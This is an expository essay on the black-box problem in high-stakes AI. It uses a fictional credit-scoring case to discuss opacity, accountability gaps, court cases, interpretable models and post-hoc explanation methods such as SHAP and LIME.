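# Transparency, checkpoints and repeated stress tests as answers to the black box problem in high-stakes AI

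## What makes a learned system a black box

A system is a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it turns one into the other. The term is older than today's AI (the philosopher Mario Bunge published a general theory of black boxes in 1963), but it now mostly refers to computer systems that learn from data. Lenders use such systems to score applicants, hospitals to read scans and employers to sort job applications. The large general-purpose models that AI companies release are also systems of this kind. When one of these systems contributes to a bad decision, often nobody can work out the reasons for it, which makes it hard to settle who is accountable and on what evidence. Regulators, companies and researchers commonly propose three safeguards: making the system or its maker more transparent, examining the system at set checkpoints, and stress-testing it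 repeatedly. How much any of these can help depends on why people cannot see into the system, which can happen for several different reasons.

### How training produces a rule that nobody wrote

People write the rules in an ordinary program. A programmer at a lender might write a rule that refuses anyone who earns less than £18,000 or who missed more than two payments in the past year. Somebody chose each threshold, and a colleague can ask that person why. If the program turns away the wrong customer, an engineer can find the line that caused the error and change it. Large ordinary programs do become hard to follow, especially once the people who wrote them have left, but someone still wrote each line for a reason.

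A learned model comes about differently. The developer collects examples, picks a type of model with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), and picks a measure of error, called the loss. Software then makes predictions on the examples, compares them with what actually happened, works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the loss, makes that change, and starts again. For neural networks, the type of model behind today's chatbots, one step of this looks like

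θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. People wrote this loop, and it is short and readable. The rule that the finished model applies to new cases sits in the values of θ, and nobody wrote those.

For example, a fictional lender called Larkfield makes personal loans using a credit model bought from a software vendor. The vendor trained the model on 400,000 past loans, each with a record of whether the borrower defaulted and 300 variables, including the borrower's income, time at current address, card balances and the hour the application arrived. It used gradient boosting, a method that adds up a long series of small decision trees. This is a realistic choice, since gradient boosting made up 32% of all the AI uses that firms reported in *Artificial intelligence in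 UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), against 10% for the next most common type.

The vendor's software began by giving every past borrower the same estimate, a 5% chance of default, because 5% of them had in fact defaulted. For each loan it computed the gap between the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and the estimate. It then searched for a small tree of yes-or-no questions, four questions deep, that best predicted those gaps, and added a fraction of the tree's correction to the running score. With the new estimates it computed new gaps and fitted a second tree to them, and it went on like this for 800 rounds. In symbols, each round sets

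F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η·h_m(x)

where x is a borrower's data, h_m is the new tree and F is the score so far. The score is in log-odds, a scale on which contributions can simply be added; the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−F)) turns it back into a probability.

A tree four questions deep has 15 questions and 16 end points, each with its own number, so 800 trees have 12,000 questions and 12,800 numbers. Nobody at the vendor chose any of them. The vendor's staff chose the data, the variables, the depth of the trees and the number of rounds, and Larkfield chose to refuse anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 8%. These were all human decisions, but no one decided what the model should do with a particular applicant.

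One such applicant is Ruth Oram, a self-employed gardener who asks Larkfield for £6,000 to replace her work van. The model estimates her chance of default at 11%. Larkfield turns her down in a one-line letter saying that she did not meet its lending criteria.

### Secrecy, missing knowledge and scale

A system is a black box to a person who lacks access to it or cannot understand it. Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three causes of this opacity in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), now a standard reference on the subject. An organisation may keep the system secret, or the person may lack the technical knowledge to read it. The scale of machine learning and the way it works may also make the system hard to understand, even for an expert with full access.

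Ruth first encounters secrecy. The vendor treats the model as a trade secret, and its contract forbids Larkfield to share it. Larkfield also keeps its 8% cut-off secret, partly for fear that applicants would adjust their answers to get under it. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale made this kind of opacity famous in *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about the companies that run search engines, compile personal reputations and move money. Pasquale uses "black box" to mean both a device that records everything, as on an aircraft, and a system whose workings nobody outside can see. He compares the situation to a one-way mirror, because firms gather ever more data about people who can learn very little about what the firms do with it. Publishing the model and the cut-off would end this form of opacity, though the vendor might lose business and applicants might game Larkfield's application process.

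If the vendor does publish, Ruth can download a file with thousands of thresholds and correction values, and she has no idea what a log-odds is. But a debt charity's analyst or a journalist with the right training can now read the file for her. Burrell's own remedy was to teach more people how code and computation work, but an expert's help is more practical for someone who needs a van this month.

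The starting estimate of 5% corresponds to a log-odds score of about −2.94, and Ruth's 11% to about −2.09, so the 800 trees together raised her score by 0.85. A rise of just over 0.50 would have been enough for a refusal. The analyst can look up which end point Ruth reached in each tree and check the whole sum in a spreadsheet. But the average contribution is about a thousandth of a point, some trees raised her score while others lowered it, and no single tree decided the outcome. The trees also mean little individually. Tree 23 might use time at address only for people with more than £2,140 on their cards, and the software fitted that tree to the errors left by the previous 22. The analyst ends up with a complete and correct account of the arithmetic, but still can't give Ruth a reason for the refusal.

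Burrell describes this as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a great many variables and the way people reason and interpret meaning. One example in the article is a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining how to spot an 8 would talk about loops and crossings, but the network does not divide the task this way, and a picture of its internal weights looks like smudges. Publishing the system cannot remove this kind of opacity, because it does not come from anyone withholding information. Large language models are the clearest example. Companies have put the complete weights of many of them online, and anyone who downloads them gets billions of numbers. Developers can reduce the problem by building models small enough to follow or by using separate methods to explain a model's outputs afterwards, but both take much more work than opening the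 file.

In practice the three forms overlap, and complexity can serve as an excuse for secrecy ("you would not understand it anyway"). Pasquale describes finance as hidden under technical complexity, secrecy and laws that threaten whistleblowers with prison. Alan Rubel, reviewing the book for *Business Ethics Quarterly*, wondered whether the black boxes of search, reputation and finance have anything in common apart from being obscure. His question is fair, and Burrell's distinctions show why it matters for policy, since a duty to disclose would deal with the vendor's contract but do very little to make the 800 trees easier to understand.

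### Opaque to whom

The same model can be a black box to one person and much less of one to another, because opacity depends on access and understanding. The vendor's engineers have the file, the training data and the skills, so their only obstacle is the model's scale. Larkfield can see the inputs and outputs of the model it deployed, but its contract gives it no right to look inside, and it may employ nobody who could understand what is there. A financial regulator can often use legal powers to get past secrecy, but is then limited by how many specialists it has. Ruth faces the secrecy, the lack of expertise and the model's scale together.

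The vendor, in turn, does not know how Larkfield settled on 8%. Ruth may know that one of the missed payments on her record was her bank's mistake, but neither company does. She cannot tell whether that payment made any difference, so she does not know if correcting it is worth the trouble.

There is decent evidence that Larkfield's position is common among real firms. In the Bank and the FCA's 2024 survey, which drew 118 responses, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, mainly because they had bought models from other companies. Another 34% claimed "complete understanding". The two regulators published the results of a repeat survey on 26 October in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms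 took part, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire, and 86% of respondents were using AI.

In 2026, UK financial firms reported understanding the AI they had built far better than the AI they had bought. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of AI developed internally, while 24% claimed it for third-party AI. For third-party AI, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contract terms. Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. These figures suggest that firms are relying more on the kind of AI they understand least. They do not show whether understanding rose or fell over the two years, because the answers are not on the same scale and, as DIGIT notes, the regulators warned that changes in respondents and survey scope limit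 comparisons.

These answers are firms' own assessments of themselves, and "deep knowledge" could mean several things. A bank that built a gradient-boosted model knows its data, code and purpose, and could honestly claim deep knowledge without being able to say why the model scored one customer at 11%. The gap between 77% and 24% therefore probably reflects secrecy and missing expertise far more than scale, which affects home-built models too. On scale, participants at roundtables with the Bank of England said that the traditional compliance emphasis on understanding a model's inner workings is "not tenable" for complex AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Firms that would have to explain their models have an obvious interest in saying so, but the Larkfield arithmetic suggests they have a point.

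Firms that buy AI systems could in principle negotiate for more access, but the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that AI providers varied in how well they understood the requirements on regulated firms, which slowed contract negotiations. Several participants wanted the Bank to bring financial and technology companies together to agree minimum standards.

### High-stakes use and the three safeguards

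Opacity is often harmless, as when a music service suggests a song without explaining why. It becomes a problem in high-stakes use, meaning use in which an error can seriously harm a person's health, liberty, livelihood or rights, or can harm many people at once. This definition depends only on what people do with a system. Larkfield's use of its 800 trees to decide on Ruth's van is high-stakes because a mistake may cost her the season's income, but using the same trees to decide who gets a marketing email would not be. The last part of the definition covers cases such as the release of a powerful general-purpose model, where one flaw affects everyone who uses the model and some people who do not.

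High-stakes use also differs from the "materiality" that UK firms report to their regulators. In the 2024 survey, the Bank and the FCA defined materiality by a use's impact, such as financial exposure, the number of customers affected and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. Wraight notes that about 7% of reported systems counted as highly material in 2026, down from 16% two years before, although their absolute number had grown. A lender could reasonably give a low rating to a model that wrongly refuses a few hundred gardeners, because the errors might never threaten its solvency, even though the model's use is high-stakes for the gardeners.

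For uses like this, transparency means giving people information about the system or the organisation behind it, so that Ruth, Larkfield or a regulator can see more of how the refusal came about. A checkpoint is a set point where somebody must check the system against a criterion before it can proceed, for instance before Larkfield scores its first real customer. A stress test runs the system under conditions that are harder than those the vendor developed it in, or simply different, such as applications from a recession when all the training data come from good years. The proposal is to repeat these tests because both the model and the world change.

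The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) is an early official document that combines transparency, checkpoints and repeated stress tests. The European Commission appointed the group, and the guidelines are voluntary. The group held that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and derived seven requirements from this, including transparency. It also recommended impact assessments before and during a system's development, deployment and use, and testing that starts early and includes "red teams", people who deliberately try to break the system. For black boxes, where nobody can explain why a model produced a particular output, the group wanted other measures, such as keeping records that let people trace how the system was built and used, making audits possible, and communicating openly about what the system can do. It did not say how far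 these measures would make up for the missing explanation.

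## How opacity creates an accountability gap

Ruth complains to Larkfield, which replies that it has reviewed her application and stands by the refusal. She then goes to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a British body that settles disputes between financial firms and their customers and can order a firm to pay compensation. Larkfield now has to account for the refusal to the ombudsman, but it can do so only partly.

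### An actor answering to a forum

Researchers who study algorithms often take their definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who developed it to study the European Union. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a manager or a journalist.

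By this definition, a company that publishes information about itself is not yet accountable, because no particular forum has to examine what it publishes. Bovens therefore treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability. He also requires that the actor could face consequences, since otherwise it is only volunteering information. He uses "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries can get people redress even though they cannot punish anyone.

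Larkfield has a forum, an obligation and something to lose. It can tell the ombudsman that the model's estimate was above the cut-off and that its staff applied the cut-off correctly. But if the ombudsman asks why the estimate was 11%, and in particular whether the missed payment that was really her bank's mistake made the difference, Larkfield has no way to find out. The ombudsman could still rule against Larkfield, but it would be guessing whether the refusal came from a false record, from something irrelevant such as the hour she applied, or from a sound reading of her finances.

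This is an accountability gap, where harm occurs and nobody can make anyone answer for it properly. In Ruth's case the explanation fails first, and the questioning and judgement fail because they depend on it. Gaps can also arise elsewhere, and the literature uses similar names for several quite different problems.

### Many hands, learning machines and four kinds of gap

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability. She assumed that people deserve blame for a harm when they caused it and were at fault, and described four barriers to establishing blame. So many people contribute to a system that nobody can say who caused the harm (the "many hands" problem). Developers present errors as "bugs", an unavoidable hazard of software. People blame the computer, which is not a moral agent. And software companies use licence terms to disclaim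 liability for software they own.

Many hands contributed to Ruth's refusal. Her bank recorded a payment wrongly, a credit bureau passed the record on, the vendor chose the training data, other programmers wrote the boosting software, and Larkfield set the cut-off. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning makes this problem worse because developers build on models that other companies trained, each already the work of many people. Machine learning also makes the excuse about bugs more believable. If a skin cancer detector scored 94% in testing, its developers can describe any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%, and if its accuracy later falls, they can call that a bug too.

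Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing a harm through such a system as a solvable technical problem. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this from a low-stakes setting. The researchers built a recommender system in which nine components propose items and later stages merge and rank them, and examined 258,809 cases of an item appearing or failing to appear in a user's list. In one case, *Mary Poppins* missed the top ten. Switching off one component alone changed nothing, but switching it off when three others were already off moved the film up to sixth, because that component had been supporting the film's competitors.

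The researchers counted a component as responsible if it became decisive after other changes that left the outcome the same. Switching off components one at a time found at most 7.45% of the responsible ones. Some of this result follows from their definition, which includes components that matter only in combination. Still, this is the obvious way to look for responsible components, and here it would have missed nearly all of them. The researchers could find more because they had the whole system and could rerun it as often as they liked, which no ombudsman can do with Larkfield's model.

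In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what to expect, and this transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning in use breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss a costly meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own parameters to the building's traffic, and nobody in the building told it to do so. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and that society must either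 give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or live with the gap.

Matthias's argument fits Larkfield's model less well than it fits the lift, because the vendor fixed the 800 trees before selling them and they do not change in use. The vendor could have run any application through the model in advance, though not every combination of 300 variables. Matthias also concedes, in a footnote, that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. This is a large concession because somebody decides to sell or install nearly every system of this kind.

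In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described one of at least four gaps. He described the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame because nobody intended, foresaw or controlled the outcome. A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their conduct to each other, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI system's diagnosis. Larkfield's call-centre staff have this problem when Ruth calls. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, often because it has handed its discretion to programmers and private contractors. Larkfield is a private firm, but a council that used the same model to award hardship loans would have this gap.

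The fourth, the active responsibility gap, concerns the duty to prevent future harm. The people who build or use a system may not see that they have this duty, or may lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. One example would be a Larkfield manager who never asked what happens to applicants with mistakes on their credit records. A readable model would help the call-centre staff a great deal but would not give this manager a reason to care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore hold that making algorithms explainable is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing the gaps.

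### Does answering for a decision require its reasons?

The case that black boxes destroy accountability can be put as a short argument:

1. To answer for a decision, somebody has to give the reasons for it.
2. Nobody can give the reasons for an opaque model's decision.
3. So nobody can answer for an opaque model's decisions.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but neither premise is true without qualification.

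Strict liability seems to be a counterexample to the claim that answering for a harm requires giving reasons. It makes somebody pay for a harm whether or not they were at fault, as when a manufacturer has to compensate a person injured by a defective product. Nobody has to explain how the mistake happened. Legislators could apply the same rule to AI.

This works much better for crashes than for loans. When a self-driving car hits a cyclist, everyone can see that something went wrong. But suppose Ruth is one of 100 applicants given an 11% risk of default, and the estimate is exactly right for the group. Then 11 would default, and a lender with an 8% cut-off would turn away 89 people who would have repaid, even though its model made no error. No one can find out whether Ruth is one of the 89, because she never got the loan. If her refusal was wrong, it was wrong because of how the model reached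 its estimate, for instance by relying on the bank's mistake. An ombudsman would need to know how the model reached that estimate before awarding her anything, unless the law compensated everyone a lender refuses.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have other objections to relying on liability alone. The law requires proof of harm and causation, so risky conduct that happens to hurt nobody goes unpunished, and a rich company may simply pay and carry on. Establishing who pays also does not settle who did wrong or how to prevent a repeat. These objections seem right, but strict liability remains a reasonable way to compensate people where the harm is obvious. In Bovens's terms, it supplies consequences without an explanation, which is useful but falls short of accountability.

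A better objection is that an organisation can answer for its choice to use the model. Larkfield may have no idea why the model gave Ruth 11%, but it knows why it bought the model, what evidence it asked for, how it chose the cut-off and what it does about complaints. A forum can question the people who made these decisions about their reasons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads while knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. If the car kills someone, it is fair to blame the manager, who should have known better. They consider it more controversial to blame developers, who have less say in such decisions.

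For this to work, the forum needs a standard for what a careful organisation would have done. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. They think the same can hold for AI if developers make failures as rare as technology allows and limit the risk to each individual. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, while reasonable care with AI is still disputed. They also worry that basing the threshold on technical feasibility would let engineers decide how much risk everyone else must accept.

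So an organisation can answer for deploying an opaque model, but its answer is only as good as the evidence it had. The UK survey found that firms that buy AI often rely on the vendor's assurances, but a lender with nothing else to cite would have a poor answer. It would have a better one if it had tested the model itself on thousands of past applicants. Those results could justify using the model, but they would concern applicants in general, so Ruth might still not know whether it had made a mistake about her.

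The other premise, that nobody can give the reasons for an opaque model's decision, depends on what "reasons" means. If it means causes, the premise is false for Larkfield's model, because an analyst can check all of its arithmetic. If it means an account that an ombudsman could assess, the premise is only partly true. The vendor could rerun Ruth's application with the missed payment deleted. If her estimate fell from 11% to 7%, the ombudsman would learn that she lost the loan because of the bank's mistake, without anyone having to understand the 800 trees. That may be the only question that matters to Ruth, though each rerun answers just one question and requires the vendor's cooperation.

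### The double-standard debate

Human decision-makers also have trouble giving their real reasons. Suppose a loan officer at Larkfield refused Ruth because she wore muddy boots to the interview, but wrote "irregular income" on the form and sincerely believed it. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that much human judgement works this way, with people often misunderstanding their own motives and inventing respectable explanations afterwards. It quotes a researcher who thinks that human credit checkers treat well-dressed applicants better than scruffy ones. The paper also points out that the brain is largely a black box, yet no one asks judges to explain their sentences by describing their neurons.

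Zerilli and colleagues conclude that it is a double standard to demand the inner workings of an algorithm. People justify their actions by citing beliefs, aims and considerations, and algorithms should offer the same type of explanation. They support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but object to explanations that describe a system's architecture when a few sentences about what mattered in the decision would serve people better.

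If they are right about human beings, giving reasons cannot mean revealing the process that actually produced the decision, because then nobody could answer for human decisions either. It must mean something weaker, like offering a justification that the forum can examine and reject. The loan officer can do this, since the ombudsman can check Ruth's accounts and find that her income is regular.

Psychology may explain why people treat human and algorithmic decisions differently. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. This helps explain the demand for algorithmic transparency, but people may want transparency for a bad reason and still ought to have it.

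*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) argues that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. Its main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people after an automatic stability system pushed the nose of a Boeing 737 Max down. The explanation that helps prevent another crash is that the design relied heavily on one sensor, which failed. It would not help to say that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to lower the nose, although people explain each other's actions this way. People can inspect and change the design of an algorithm far more easily than the wiring of a brain, so they bear more responsibility for it and should ask more of it. The paper presents the higher standard as a default that other considerations can override, for example if it kept a powerful but opaque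 system out of use where that system could lead to a breakthrough.

The Boeing example is not ideal for learned models, because engineers designed that system and could find the fault in the design. Larkfield's model has no obvious equivalent of the single sensor. But the argument from control still applies. The vendor can run Ruth's application through the model a thousand times with small changes and accurately record what it does each time. A loan officer couldn't be tested this way, because they would remember Ruth from the first meeting.

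Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if AI systems are as transparent as people, the same standard should not apply to both. Human opacity is familiar and roughly the same from one person to the next, whereas AI systems differ widely and change fast, so their opacity may be more dangerous. Hill's extreme example is a system that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would do. His more ordinary one is systems that discriminate in new ways. Hill asserts the difference in danger more than he demonstrates it, and it surely varies from system to system, since a small credit model is less alien than a large language model.

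Bovens's definition implies another difference between the loan officer and the model. The officer can appear before the ombudsman, answer follow-up questions and lose the job, and knowing this may make the officer more careful. Accountability for human decisions has always depended partly on having someone who can be embarrassed, corrected or dismissed, not only on people reporting their motives correctly. Replacing the officer with a model removes that person, even if the model's explanations are just as good. Larkfield would have to name someone else to be accountable for the decisions.

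### Loomis and Horizon

Courts have dealt with similar problems in two cases. In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The tool rated Loomis as high risk, and the judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how the tool weighed the answers used to calculate the scores.

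Loomis argued that the use of a secret scoring method in his sentencing violated his right to due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, partly because he could check much of the information that went into the scores and because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court ruled that a score must not be the deciding factor in a sentence, and it ordered that future reports warn judges about the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its method. Even with the warning, judges still don't know how the scores are calculated. The company could have explained this, so the accountability gap existed because the law let it keep the method secret, not because the tool was too complex to understand.

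Programmers at Fujitsu and a company it took over wrote Horizon, the accounting software for Britain's Post Office branches, without using machine learning. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of these branches. Horizon sometimes reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office demanded that subpostmasters make them up. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that relied on Horizon data. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless evidence showed otherwise. Fujitsu had records of errors in the system, but defendants generally did not have access to them. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024.

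In the Post Office scandal, subpostmasters had to explain the output of Horizon, a system they could not inspect, while the organisations that could inspect it did not have to explain anything. Nissenbaum's problem of many hands was present, since the Post Office and Fujitsu each held part of the evidence. But nobody used bugs as an excuse in the way she described, and for years the Post Office insisted that the system was reliable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had argued that bureaucracies and companies can produce responsibility gaps without learning machines, and Horizon is a very clear example.

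Both cases suggest that people can exaggerate the role of machine learning. Better access to records and methods would have given Loomis and the subpostmasters most of what they needed. Ruth needs that access too, but she would still have to interpret the 800 trees.

### Legal duty without technical evidence

Access to the evidence behind a decision is becoming harder to arrange as companies build their systems from other companies' services. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) observes that EU law is getting better at identifying which organisation must legally explain a decision, but that this organisation often does not hold the evidence. A lender may depend on a software provider, which depends on a cloud company, which runs a model from yet another company. Each may hold part of the record, and any supplier may change something without the lender noticing.

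Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but according to Jankov and Piernot, the logs commonly leave out the version of the model, the instructions and documents it received, the thresholds in force and any processing of its output. Providers also update their models, so a system that a company tested in spring may behave differently by autumn. Jankov and Piernot describe what practitioners encounter and give no figures for how often these problems occur, but their description fits what UK firms reported about the AI they buy.

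Suppose the vendor replaced the model in June and kept no copy of the old one, and the ombudsman reaches Ruth's complaint in September. Larkfield still has her application and the 11% figure, and it still has a duty to explain them. But nobody can rerun the application on the old model with the missed payment removed, so neither Ruth nor Larkfield will ever find out whether she lost the van because of the bank's mistake.

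## Understandable models and explanations of opaque ones

Rerunning Ruth's application without the missed payment would answer only one question about one refusal, and Larkfield would need a model that people can understand more fully. Developers can build an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. They can also keep an opaque model and use a separate method to explain its outputs after the fact, which is called post-hoc explanation. Researchers can also study a model's internal workings to try to establish what its parts do. A lender mostly chooses between an interpretable model and post-hoc explanations of an opaque one. Users of large language models have no interpretable alternative, so they rely on explanations, including the ones the model itself writes, and on research into its internal workings.

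### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

The best-known case for readable models comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. The argument of Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which a journal published the following year, goes roughly like this:

1. People who make or contest a high-stakes decision need an accurate account of how the model reached its output.
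2. A post-hoc explanation cannot be accurate everywhere. If it always matched the model, it could replace the model.
3. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because people can read what it actually computes.
4. When the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as income or number of arrests, developers can usually build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as an opaque one.
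5. So developers should not use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when an equally accurate interpretable one exists.

The claim about accuracy matters most, because a hospital could reasonably prefer an unreadable model if it saved more patients. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the secret scoring tool in the Loomis case, which uses more than 130 factors. The CORELS algorithm produced an alternative model with three rules. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three priors. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

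The evidence closest to Larkfield's business comes from a 2018 contest run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted an interpretable model, in which each variable adds its own amount to the score, and won a prize. Rudin, who was on that team, reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes on FICO's data.

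Readable models take more work to find. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

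A related algorithm produces scorecards with whole-number points. Rudin reproduces one that predicts the risk of rearrest within three years. A person released from prison at 22 with two prior arrests, neither for a local ordinance offence, gets one point for age and one for the arrests, and two points correspond to a 73.1% risk. With a scorecard like this at Larkfield, Ruth could cross out the points for the missed payment and add up the rest herself.

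Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, simple models exist. With limited data, it is often impossible to tell which of many models is best, because models that work quite differently make about the same number of mistakes. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. This is plausible for credit data, but it isn't guaranteed, and somebody still has to find the simple model.

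Most of Rudin's examples come from fields she had worked in, and they show that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is often absent, not that it always is. If the 800 trees ranked borrowers even slightly better than a scorecard did, Larkfield would collect the extra profit while Ruth put up with the opacity. Rudin recognises that companies make money from secret models and that many organisations have nobody who can build a good interpretable one. She therefore suggests prohibiting opaque models in certain high-stakes uses if an interpretable model performs as well, or at least making companies report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be. The weaker rule seems hard to object to, and under it Larkfield would have learned how much accuracy it gained by buying the 800 trees.

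The argument is much weaker for language and images. Nobody has built a model small enough to read that can do what a large language model does. For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture with training examples. Such a network classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But they are still neural networks, and a person can follow the final comparison but not how the network calculates that two throats are similar.

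### Dividing up Ruth's 11%

Suppose Larkfield keeps the 800 trees and adds software that explains them. A likely choice is SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the contributors. SHAP takes the difference between the model's estimate for one applicant and its average estimate, and divides it among the applicant's details.

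Larkfield's model gives an average estimate of 5% and gave Ruth 11%, so there are 6 percentage points to divide. To keep the sums short, suppose only three details matter: the missed payment, the balance on Ruth's credit cards and her short time at her address. The software needs to know what the model would predict if it had only some of these details. It cannot leave the others blank, so it fills them in with values from other borrowers, runs the model many times and averages the results. Suppose it gets these figures:

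| Details of Ruth's that the model has | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Missed payment | 8% |
| Card balance | 6% |
| Address | 6% |
| Missed payment and card balance | 10% |
| Missed payment and address | 9% |
| Card balance and address | 7% |
| All three | 11% |

The missed payment adds 3 points on its own (from 5% to 8%), but it adds 4 if the model already has the card balance (from 6% to 10%), because some of the trees penalise the combination. How much a detail adds therefore depends on when it comes in. SHAP deals with this by averaging over every possible order:

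| Order in which the details come in | Missed payment | Card balance | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, balance, address | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Payment, address, balance | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Balance, payment, address | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Balance, address, payment | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Address, payment, balance | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Address, balance, payment | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **3.5** | **1.5** | **1** |

The contributions add up to Ruth's estimate: 5 + 3.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 11. The general formula for the contribution of detail i is

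φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of details, S runs over every group of details that leaves out i, and v(S) is the average estimate when the model has only the details in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the group S comes before i. With 300 variables there are about 10^90 groups, so the software cannot try them all. For tree models it can use the structure of the trees to get the answer quickly, and for other models it usually estimates the answer from a sample.

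This explanation is useful to Ruth because it shows that more than half of her extra risk comes from a payment that her bank recorded wrongly, so it is worth getting the bank to correct it. But she cannot work out from the 3.5 points what the model would predict after the correction. Subtracting them from 11% gives 7.5%, whereas, judging by the table, a rerun would give about 7%. Both are below Larkfield's 8% cut-off, but if the cut-off were 7.3%, she would wrongly conclude from the subtraction that she still had no chance.

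The contributions also depend on which other borrowers supply the missing values. Ruth might get quite different numbers if she were compared with other self-employed people, for example. The contributions would add up even if the model were useless, because they describe the model's behaviour, not whether Ruth would repay.

A counterfactual explanation instead gives a small change that would have reversed the decision. Larkfield might tell Ruth that it would have lent to her if she had owed £2,000 less on her cards. Rudin objects that the smallest change depends on the person. For Ruth, one phone call to the bank may be much easier than finding £2,000, but the software has no data on that.

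LIME, another popular method, dates from 2016. It makes many altered copies of Ruth's application, runs them all through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. LIME can easily give a different result from SHAP. If LIME changes Ruth's card balance by only a few hundred pounds, the balance may never cross a threshold in the trees, and it will seem not to matter. SHAP replaces her balance with those of other borrowers, some of whom owe nothing, and attributes 1.5 points to it.

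### Explanations that disagree or mislead

The best-known experiments on the quality of such explanations are several years old and tested models much smaller than today's language models. But lenders still use the kinds of models that were tested.

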